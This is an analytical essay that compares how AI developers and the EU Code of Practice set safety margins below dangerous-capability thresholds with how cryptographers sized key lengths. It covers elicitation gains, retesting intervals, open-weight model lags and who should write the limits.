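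The older biological threshold, which concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, no longer needs much of a margin. Anthropic says it will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, and once these are in place, exactly when a model crosses the threshold matters less. The distance that matters now is the one to the next threshold, where a model could substitute for one of the few hundred specialists whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new chemical or biological weapons. The policy specifies what Anthropic will do at that threshold but sets no earlier point at which it must start to prepare.

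One way for Anthropic to meet its threshold for automated research is to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Because an expectation is enough, Anthropic can act before the acceleration appears in its data. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, so if effective compute would otherwise grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. The policy also says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements, but version 3.4 does not add any.

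Since April the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company stopped releasing new advanced models to the general public on 30 November. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the aim was for safety and security measures to keep up with development. A discretionary pause can provide a margin, but outsiders cannot predict from the policy when Anthropic will pause.

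### OpenAI's lower bound

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a trial version from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. This was the shortest testing interval among the three companies' policies. OpenAI would also test versions of a model that had no safeguards and that it had fine-tuned for the misuse in question.

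The April 2025 revision has no such interval. It defines two levels of danger. At "High", a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. At "Critical", a model could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. Testers are to approximate the high end of what attackers could draw out of the model, using the best agent software available. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model.

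In its framework, OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use, and says it incorporates this uncertainty into its assessments. The framework leaves how to do so to the judgement of an internal safety group and OpenAI's leadership. If two members of that group agreed on every test score, but one wanted to add 5% for future elicitation and the other wanted to double the result, nothing in the framework would show which of them was closer to the policy.

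OpenAI also decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model may have reached a capability threshold, and it looks more closely at any model that reaches them. These scores could leave a margin if OpenAI set them low enough, but the framework doesn't specify how far below the threshold they should be.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. Some of OpenAI's newer precautions apply whether or not a model is near a threshold. Its September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence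 like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats that as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes layers of protection that begin at the research stage, including sandboxes that contain a model during experiments. A sandbox still helps if testers have underestimated the model, much as a hybrid key exchange can still protect data if one of its two methods is weaker than cryptographers thought.

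### Google DeepMind's alert levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a warning level below each capability threshold. In the first version, from May 2024, DeepMind said it would run "early warning evaluations" to flag a model that might reach the threshold before the next round of tests. It aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, with an adequate safety buffer to cover the gap between rounds.

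This is the same idea as Anthropic's 2023 buffer, except that DeepMind never said how large its buffer was. With tests at every sixfold rise, the buffer would have had to exceed a factor of six to guarantee that a test fell within it. The February 2025 version dropped the intervals and began calling the lower line the alert threshold. DeepMind said it might test more often or move the alert threshold if the rate of progress suggested that the buffer had become too small. The third version, published in September 2025, kept the alert thresholds.

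When a model reaches an alert threshold, DeepMind must prepare a response but need not yet treat the model as dangerous. Anthropic's burden-of-proof rule combines these two decisions. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks in 2025, DeepMind judged that the model was still below the actual threshold and that a successor might cross it in the foreseeable future, so it began work on a response plan. NIST's "deprecated" label similarly falls between acceptable and disallowed, but NIST leaves the data's owner to decide whether to accept the risk, while DeepMind makes that decision itself.

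An alert threshold set below the danger threshold gives a developer time to build safeguards. A developer that learns of a danger only when a model crosses the danger threshold has to delay the release while it builds them, or release the model without them. But the alert is useful only if it comes early enough, and outsiders cannot check that without knowing how far apart the two thresholds are.

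### The European safety margin

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further than any of the company policies by explicitly requiring a safety margin. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose what EU law calls systemic risk. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses this risk. Companies that sign the chapter must assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation.

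For each danger, a company defines measurable levels of risk and decides which are acceptable. It must then leave a safety margin when it applies those criteria to a model. The margin has to be appropriate to the danger, and to take account of limits, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- **The sources of the risk**, for example improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment.
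- **The assessment itself**, for example under-elicitation, or how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.
- **The safeguards**, for example the possibility that people will get around them.

A company may go on developing, selling or using the model only if the risks are still acceptable with the margin included.

The Code's reference to past accuracy is the closest any of these documents comes to cryptographers' practice of comparing old forecasts with the keys people have since broken. A company that had repeatedly underestimated its models would presumably have to leave a larger margin. But it would first have to record its assessments and find out how wrong they were. The Code gives no method for turning that record into a margin, and no number or unit for the margin.

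In their report on each model, companies have to justify why the risks are acceptable, give details of the margin, and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. They send the report to the European Commission's AI Office. They have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may never learn what margin a company chose.

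Signing the Code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. But the EU's AI Act requires every provider of such a model, whether or not it has signed, to evaluate the model and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. Following the Code is a recognised way to show compliance, and a company that doesn't sign has to show it another way.

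These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Code has no penalties of its own, so any fine would be for breaking the Act. To punish a company for too thin a margin, the Commission would therefore have to argue that the company had failed to assess or reduce its risks adequately, and it would have no published figure to cite.

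### Safeguards before proof

Developers have applied safeguards early, usually because they could no longer rule out a danger. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, though it had not determined that the model had crossed the biological threshold. In one trial, participants who used the model to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic said it had been able to rule out the danger for every earlier model but could not for Opus 4. It did rule it out for Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, which kept the lower level of protection.

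OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and run programs for its user. It rated the system "High" for biological and chemical risk, a level it defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

In neither case did the company measure how far the model was from the threshold. The margin was as wide as the uncertainty in the tests. This kind of caution is relatively easy when the safeguards are ready and affect few customers. Filters on dangerous biology get in the way of some researchers, but most people never ask about the subject. Halting training would have been much harder, and these two decisions don't show that a developer would do so on equally uncertain evidence.

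Anthropic took a smaller step with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It judged that the model had not crossed its first threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic therefore wrote a report for Opus 4.6 much like the one required above the threshold, without having to conclude that the model had crossed it.

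On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger monitoring and security. It cited a recent security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The framework requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI would have strengthened them two weeks later if it had waited for that conclusion.

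Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most unusual case. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had reached the threshold, judging by its overall pace and the models it expects to build rather than those it already has. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

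Anthropic had good reason not to wait for the data, because much of the evidence comes late. The research behind a model is finished before the model's scores show faster progress. Zinner notes that the company had acknowledged identifying a past significant acceleration only after it had happened. Under the EU's Code, companies are to consider how accurate similar assessments have been, and here that record would support a wider margin.

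The summer's figures show how small the margin was. Anthropic's August report said progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved leaned toward thinking they had not. An alert level of, say, 1.5 would have settled the matter months earlier on the same figures.

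METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, and called the threshold an "early warning". This points to another kind of margin, between the threshold and the harm. If a developer sets the threshold well below the dangerous level, a model can cross it unnoticed for a few months without disaster. Lenstra and Verheul did something similar when they required keys to be as hard to break as DES was in 1982, rather than merely unbreakable. Nobody has measured this margin for Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic did not say in its filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, so outsiders cannot tell how early the November decision was.

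### The margins side by side

| Policy | Form of margin | Number | What it covers | Justification given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Tests give a warning below the threshold | 6 times effective compute, with tests every 4 times or three months | Mainly growth between tests | Larger than the test interval |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Allowance for further work on the model | 1% of training cost | Elicitation techniques known at the time, including use by a thief | None |
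| Anthropic, May 2025 | Headroom, and safeguards if it cannot rule out a crossing | None, but tests every 4 times or six months | Modification or theft in the months after testing | Informal forecasts |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A strong argument for safety; expected acceleration counts toward the research threshold | None | Depends on the argument | Made case by case in published reports |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Frequent tests | Every 2 times effective compute | Growth between tests | To catch any significant change |
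| OpenAI, April 2025 | Test results count as a lower bound | None | Later elicitation | Internal judgement |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Early warning tests with a buffer | None for the buffer; tests every 6 times or three months | Growth between tests | The gap between rounds |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Alert threshold | None published | Progress before the next tests | Adjusted if progress speeds up |
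| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Required safety margin | None | Later capability gains, errors in assessment, failing safeguards | Each company must justify its own to the AI Office |

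## How large a margin a capability threshold would need

Lenstra and Verheul could calculate a key length because they had settled four things: a unit for the work an attack takes, a recognised starting point (DES in 1982), a rate at which attackers improve, and a habit of leaning toward caution when unsure. To calculate the margin below a capability threshold, a developer would need counterparts of all four. Researchers have proposed some since 2023, but the proposals don't fit together, and there is very little evidence about the rate.

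### A unit for dangerous ability

A margin is a distance, so it needs a scale on which equal steps mean roughly the same thing. Percentage scores don't provide one, because going from 40% to 50% on a test may take a small improvement or a large one, depending on how hard the remaining questions are.

METR (2024) designed a score partly so that developers could use it to state a safety buffer. METR sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 tasks take one to four minutes, and tasks at each level take four times as long as those at the level below, up to level 6, where a task can take 256 hours. The score is the sum of the model's average success rates at each level. For example, a model that completes every task at level 0, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the next four levels, and none at higher levels scores 3.34. Four to the power 3.34 is about 100, so the model's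 time horizon is about 100 minutes. Each extra point multiplies the horizon by four, so a developer could say that a model is one level, or two doublings, below a threshold, much as a cryptographer counts bits.

METR points out that the time a person needs for a task is a poor measure of how hard the task is for a model, or how dangerous. It had also not verified that the score rises smoothly with training compute. And the score covers only systems that act on their own, so it doesn't help with a model that advises a novice on biology. The usual threshold there is "significant" help, which is too vague for anyone to set a measured margin below it. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025), on biological thresholds, concedes that each developer has to judge what counts as significant.

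This is a serious objection to borrowing anything from key length tables. The Mips Year was also a rough unit, but cryptographers could manage with it because every attack they considered takes computing, which they can count. Dangerous abilities have no such common ingredient. A separate unit for each threat seems more realistic than one for all of them, and the time horizon is already a usable candidate for autonomous hacking.

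### A starting point

Lenstra and Verheul had DES in 1982 as their standard. An AI developer could likewise point to something the world already lives with.

One candidate for the baseline is the help that people could get in a particular year. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in May 2025 Anthropic compared what attackers could do with its model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023, while OpenAI used the tools of 2021 as its baseline. If developers instead compared each new model with whatever was available at the time, including last year's models, every step would look small while the total danger grew. The Forum worries that a fixed year may be too inflexible as the world changes. Lenstra and Verheul had a formula for adjusting their 1982 baseline for later years, but nobody has one for converting the help available in 2023 into an acceptable level of help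 in 2026.

Another candidate for the starting point is an older generation of models. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers who are behind the leaders, treats a model as safe from catastrophic risk if it scores well below human experts and the best models of early 2024, and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. For a multiple-choice test on laboratory protocols, METR lists reference scores of 79% for a human expert and 57.4% for GPT-4o, and leaves the threshold for the developer to fill in. This is the closest counterpart to DES in 1982, because many people had used those older models without causing a catastrophe. But the developer of the world's most capable model, for which the threshold matters most, cannot use this starting point because its model is stronger than any with a track record.

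Any starting point also assumes a particular attacker. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and GovAI, observe that developers are giving up on finding the most a model could ever do and increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of it in a given time. Cryptographers ask nearly the same question when they choose a key length to withstand an attacker with a given budget for a given period. The paper adds an attacker whom testers can hardly imitate, one who combines the model with restricted assets such as classified data or a government's private expertise.

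### A rate of progress

Many rates have been published, but most measure the wrong thing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, find that METR's time horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, as did training compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. The standard figure, for initial training between 2012 and 2023, is about threefold a year. MIRI's own figure for 2023 to 2025, which includes later training, is 16-fold to 60-fold a year. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, estimates about fourfold a year from successive versions of the Qwen models, and stresses how few data points it has.

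A sixfold buffer would last about 20 months at a growth rate of threefold a year, and about five months at 60-fold. But all of these rates describe how new models improve on old ones, while a margin for elicitation depends on how much better people become at using the same model.

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos started from the survey by Davidson and colleagues and looked for a yearly trend in compute-equivalent gains. They got only very rough estimates and concluded that the data were insufficient. Many of their inputs were guesses, and the calculation relied on an "average task" that they could not properly define. They recommended experiments on how well different techniques combine, and on tests of dangerous capabilities themselves.

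Goemans and colleagues still think it is difficult to base safety decisions on such forecasts. They are most hopeful about forecasting the gains from extra computing time, for which researchers have begun to find scaling laws. Gains from agent software are harder to extrapolate, and even the present gain from restricted assets is hard to estimate.

Elicitation may have no steady trend. Factoring methods also departed from the trend Lenstra and Verheul predicted, but their recommended keys lasted because the error made the keys longer than necessary. A margin can therefore be large enough despite a bad forecast, if the forecast errs toward caution. However, nobody knows in which direction a forecast of elicitation would err, and the jump from 13% to 95% on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that some errors would be large.

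Davidson and colleagues suggest looking instead for a ceiling on how much all possible techniques together can add. If researchers could establish one, a developer could leave that much margin without needing to know how quickly people use it up. Nobody has done so yet. Some critics argue that the underlying model already provides a ceiling, since the most impressive agent systems have needed the best models of their day. Goemans and colleagues reply that even if the ceiling does not rise, more and more people can get near it.

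### Ways of leaning toward caution

AI researchers have proposed several equivalents of Lenstra and Verheul's habit of underestimating the attacker's work.

The simplest way to add a margin is to make a test easier to "pass", so that the warning comes sooner. Davidson and colleagues propose lowering either the success rate at which a task counts as passed or the number of tasks a model must pass. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and set the warning level at passing half the tasks. A 10% rule protects against someone who keeps trying, because if attempts are independent, 22 of them give about a 90% chance of at least one success. But it doesn't protect against a new technique that lets the model do a task it previously always failed.

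METR would have the developer raise the measured score after testing, to allow for further training or for some number of months of elicitation, and compare the adjusted score with the threshold. The number of months works like a protection period. METR did not say how large the adjustment should be, but it offered one figure that it called very conservative: a model with a horizon below one hour seemed unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer then scaled it up fourfold. The best models have long since passed one hour. On the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tasks, they reached about two hours even with a small budget.

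A third proposal applies the margin to the level of risk. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), tentatively suggests that companies set the risk threshold for Anthropic's third safety level, or its equivalent, a hundred times lower than the one for the fourth. A factor of a hundred is between six and seven doublings. This margin is far larger than Anthropic's sixfold buffer, although the two are measured in different units. It would require risk estimates accurate to well within a factor of a hundred, which the Frontier Model Forum considers impossible for now.

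### Known gains beside the one published buffer

Anthropic's sixfold buffer of 2023 and the gains in the survey by Davidson and colleagues are comparable because both are multiples of training compute. The survey gives figures for fourteen techniques or combinations of techniques. On the test where each did best, thirteen had a gain above six and the other had a gain of about six. The median gain was a little over 20.

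But testers already used many of those techniques. An experiment that METR (2024) ran to inform safety margins comes closer to measuring what a buffer has to cover. METR gave 195 tasks to agents built on different versions of GPT-4. A simple agent completed about 5% of the tasks with the raw model and 30% with a version that OpenAI had trained further. METR then added better tools, better prompts and a checker that chose among eight possible actions at every step. The score rose to 38%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

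METR found that OpenAI's further training had helped about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. By common estimates, GPT-4 took ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5. METR's own improvements added about a third as many points as OpenAI's further training. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, METR's improvements were equivalent to roughly one doubling. This conversion is very rough and is not METR's.

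| Buffer or gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's buffer just after a test that the model barely stays below | 6 | 2.6 |
| What may remain of it just before the next test | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| METR's improvements to an already trained GPT-4 | about 2 | about 1 |
| A newer kind of answer checker, compared with the older kind | about 8 | 3 |
| Middle of the survey | a little over 20 | 4.4 |
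| Training to follow instructions, by human ratings | over 3,900 | 12 |

The buffer was smaller than the typical gain from adding a technique that testers had left out. It was large enough to cover METR's improvements immediately after a test, but perhaps not a few months later. A developer that tests carelessly therefore needs a margin several doublings larger than one that tests thoroughly.

This evidence is not enough to set the size of a margin today. Besides the survey's other weaknesses, its models are now several generations old. METR could train GPT-4 further only through OpenAI's limited public service, and it expected much more capability to be found. A compute-equivalent gain applies to one test, while Anthropic's effective compute was meant to describe the model as a whole. Neither source gives a rate of improvement, so we cannot say how many months any buffer would last.

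The buffer was also meant mainly for growth during training. Anthropic's separate 1% allowance would have covered ten of the fourteen techniques if its testers knew of them.

### What a margin costs when it is too large or too small

A longer symmetric key takes very little extra computation, but a capability threshold that triggers early can delay a product for months, including for people who would use the model for protection, for example to find and fix software flaws. So AI developers can't just choose a large margin and stop thinking about it, as users of symmetric encryption can with 128-bit keys. They are more like RSA users, for whom extra key length slows operations enough that it is worth calculating how much they need.

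How burdensome an early threshold is depends on what a developer must do when a model reaches it. METR expected that the right response to a first alarm would often be to pause and develop better tests, rather than take expensive measures against a danger that might not exist. It wanted a small team to be able to run its whole protocol in about a month for a few million dollars, which is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A wide margin is reasonable if reaching the threshold leads only to a pause for better tests, but halting development would need a stronger case. According to the Frontier Model Forum, several companies already have tiers that call for some action well before the risk becomes intolerable.

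Davidson and colleagues point out that a developer also needs less margin if it can monitor how people use a model and cut off risky uses. This helps only while the model stays on the developer's own servers. Security precautions protect nothing if anyone can already download a more capable model, and the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) exempts models from its security commitments in that case.

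Too small a margin on a capability threshold may expose more people than too short a key. An attacker has to pay to factor a new 1024-bit number for each victim, and most people aren't worth the expense. Goemans and colleagues note, however, that once someone works out a good design for agent software, it spreads freely. Other people still have to pay for computing time, but they don't have to rediscover the design, and it works on every copy of the model. A price per attack that would protect most users of a weak key may therefore protect very few people from an underestimated model.

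### Alarms that go off too often

A cautious threshold will sometimes stop a harmless model. If that happens repeatedly, staff may no longer take the threshold seriously, or management may move it. The Frontier Model Forum similarly worries that thresholds based on training compute could overwhelm evaluators with large models that have no dangerous abilities. METR worries that if a company is allowed to write new tests after an alarm, as Anthropic was under its 2023 policy, commercial pressure could lead it to write tests that produce the answer it wants.

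This is a good reason to separate an early warning from a finding of danger. In METR's template, the developer publishes two sets of scores. If a model scores below the lower set, the developer is confident that it has not reached the dangerous level. The upper set is the developer's best estimate of how a model at that level would score. A model that scores between them triggers a warning without being declared dangerous. The gap between the two sets is also a margin that outsiders can see, though it is measured only in points on particular tests.

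Publishing both would let people count how many warnings turned out to be false alarms, though a company could still ignore the warnings. If a threshold had a long record of false alarms, people could cite that record as the reason for moving it.

### Caution measured in years

The key length tables were too cautious by many years, and by nearly thirty for the latest factoring records. A sceptic could fairly ask why AI developers should imitate forecasts that were so far off.

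Capability thresholds shouldn't copy the number of years in cryptographic safety margins. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the time horizon on its hacking tasks doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, the 13-year gap that Lenstra and Verheul built in for 512-bit keys would amount to 33 doublings. If models became dangerous once they could complete two-hour tasks, a developer would have to stop at tasks that take a person less than a millionth of a second.

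Only those 13 years were deliberate. They reflected a choice about how much risk to accept, and an AI developer has to make that choice too, whatever it thinks of the forecast. METR gives the example of limiting the chance that a developer causes a catastrophe over its whole existence to 1%, which might mean less than 0.1% for the next few increases in scale.

### Whether to publish assumptions that are probably wrong

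Lenstra and Verheul's defaults turned out to be poor forecasts. But because the defaults were published, users could change any they disagreed with, and 25 years later readers could work out which rate had been wrong and by how much.

An AI developer could be just as open without a formula. METR separates the decision into the risk a developer will accept, the capability at which harm becomes plausible, and the adjustment for what people might do with the model later. Goemans and colleagues recommend a question that adds the attacker's resources and time. The EU's code requires a company to include at least one risk level that its model has not reached, so there is always a next level to measure the distance to.

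A published number can make weak evidence look strong. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities or reliably forecast those of future models. If so, a margin of "two doublings" might reassure people who should still be worried. Lenstra and Verheul took a similar risk when they published unrounded key sizes.

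Still, an explicit margin has worked better than a promise to take uncertainty into account. Anthropic's sixfold buffer was a weak number, but Anthropic could check its tests against it and admit where they fell short, which nobody could do with such a promise. But an explicit guess is useful only if someone later checks it. For elicitation, that means retesting old models with new techniques, and developers have little commercial reason to do that.

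## How long a threshold decision should stand and who should review it

A key length expires on a set date, even if nobody has reviewed the key. From then on, a federal agency must stop using it or knowingly accept the risk. A finding that an AI model is below a capability threshold has no expiry date, so it stands until somebody revisits it.

### What makes a developer test again

Nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 specify when or how often the company will evaluate its models. Some of these rules depend only on the developer's own actions. Amazon promises to test a deployed model again before any major update that could make it meaningfully more capable. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers significant changes in how the company offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. Neither rule clearly requires a new test if an outsider writes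 better agent software for an unchanged model.

Microsoft's 2025 framework calls for screening the company's most advanced models at least every six months, to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools. Naver, a South Korean internet company, chose an interval of three months, or less if performance has risen sixfold. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its six-month testing interval with a promise to publish a risk report every three to six months, which it could write without retesting an old model under new methods.

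The EU's Code of Practice has the most detailed rules. A company that signs the Code must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to think its argument that the model's risk is acceptable no longer holds. Examples include giving the model new tools or more computing time, serious incidents, and advances in testing that cast doubt on earlier evaluations. The company must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's capabilities have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

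The first exemption is a weak point because a company that hasn't looked for better elicitation will see no sign that the capabilities have changed, and so will have no reason to look.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to issue a new report when they release or substantially modify a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers less time to report most incidents.

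| Rules | Regular review | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Framework every year; reports on the most capable models every six months, with exemptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | Framework every year; summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
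| New York RAISE Act | Framework every year | 72 hours |

The yearly review covers the framework rather than each model. A company that misses any of these reviews may be breaking the rules, but its earlier finding about a model does not lapse.

In 2025, Anthropic followed a rule that treated a model as dangerous unless the company could show otherwise. A developer could adopt this rule and set a date on which any such finding expires. After that date, it would have to apply the stricter safeguards until it had retested the model with current methods. This idea comes from comparing the policies with the key tables, and none of the policies described here works that way.

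Six months is a common interval in these documents, but it isn't based on how quickly people discover better elicitation methods, because nobody has measured that rate. Some discoveries, like the agent software that outsiders wrote for ARC-AGI-3, would make any fixed interval too long. An expiry date would therefore have to be a deadline for retesting, with an earlier test whenever somebody publishes a large gain on a similar model. NIST treats its dates in much the same way, which is why it could retire Triple DES early.

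Testing every model twice a year would burden a company that sells dozens of them. It could test the strongest ones and clear the others by comparison with them, roughly as the EU's third exemption allows.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer can restrict or withdraw a model it hosts, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that publishing the weights permanently removes these options. Users can strip out any safeguards trained into the model and run their copies where nobody can monitor them.

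Open-weight models often have few safeguards to strip out. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

Published weights, like recorded ciphertext, therefore need their whole margin on the day of release, enough to cover every later elicitation gain, including gains from further training. Low running costs make some of those gains more likely. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI puts the cost of tasks that both models solved every time at $12.50 per task with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could double the open model's budget more than five times before it cost as much as the closed one.

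The margin may not need to last as long as copies of the model exist, because attackers have little reason to keep working on an older model once somebody publishes a more capable one. But the newer model then has the same problem, so its developer needs a margin too.

Outsiders can test published weights at any time without asking the developer. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre at NIST, assessed GLM-5.2 and concluded that it probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, though it was well behind the best closed American models. Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to test a hosted model thoroughly, but unlike with published weights, the developer can still act on a bad result.

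A developer can offer a model as a service before publishing its weights, so that outsiders can test it while the developer can still decide against publishing them. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and its weights in November. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August. Cryptographers attack a candidate standard in public for years before anyone has to depend on it, which is how they found the flaw in SIKE before NIST had standardised it. A month of service is a much shorter trial, but it could still give people time to look for elicitation gains.

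### How much time a restriction buys

When a developer restricts its strongest model, attackers can wait for someone to publish the weights of a model that matches it. The research group Epoch AI has estimated how long that takes for hacking abilities. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

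In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report models' scores on Epoch's cybersecurity index. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the best closed models by October scored 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

The estimated lag also depends on the end date chosen. Epoch counted back from October, but Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in August, which would make the lag four or five months. AISI compared release dates and found a lag of four to seven months for models it tested by July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it did not make a special effort to elicit their best performance. Better elicitation could therefore shorten the estimated lag even if nobody releases a new model.

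The lag in general ability seems to be shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Ergo, Amazon's open-weight model.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, which allows a rough check on these estimates. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi had matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three simulated company networks. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the restriction gained about seven months, from April until Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November.

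*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) argued that progress in open models had left little to debate about restricting Mythos. That is right if the aim is to keep its abilities from attackers permanently. AISI, however, treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the closed models to find and fix flaws first. A seven-month lag is long enough to fix a known browser flaw but far too short to replace a government's cryptography.

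Security fixes have to reach users quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

A decision to restrict a model for its hacking abilities may therefore stop being useful once other companies release models with similar abilities. After about six months, the developer should check whether the restriction still denies attackers anything they can't get elsewhere. These figures don't cover biology, where the lag could be quite different.

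### Who writes the limits

Most key tables come from organizations with nothing to sell. NIST, BSI and ANSSI are government agencies, and ECRYPT was a series of research projects. Silverman, however, worked for the research laboratory of a company that sold RSA products, and his forecast for 1024-bit keys was much more reassuring than Brent's. The latest factoring records fit Silverman's forecast better, but his employer's interest still gave readers a reason to check his argument, which they could do because he had published it.

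AI companies write their own thresholds, test their own models and interpret the results. State law largely leaves this unchanged. The passage of California's SB 53 that METR quotes requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, but doesn't set any thresholds.

In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025) would give part of the job to standards bodies such as NIST. They would agree on a list of "precursory capabilities", the components of a dangerous ability, and companies would adopt the list in their policies. Pistillo reports complaints that existing thresholds are open to different readings and that the policies lack clear mechanisms for regular updates. He also cites British government guidance that observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold.

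The obvious objection is that a standards body may be too slow. NIST asked for post-quantum methods in 2016 and issued its first standards for them in 2024. Pistillo suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could start by finding a consensus among developers. That would be quicker, but it would leave the companies that sell the models in charge for now.

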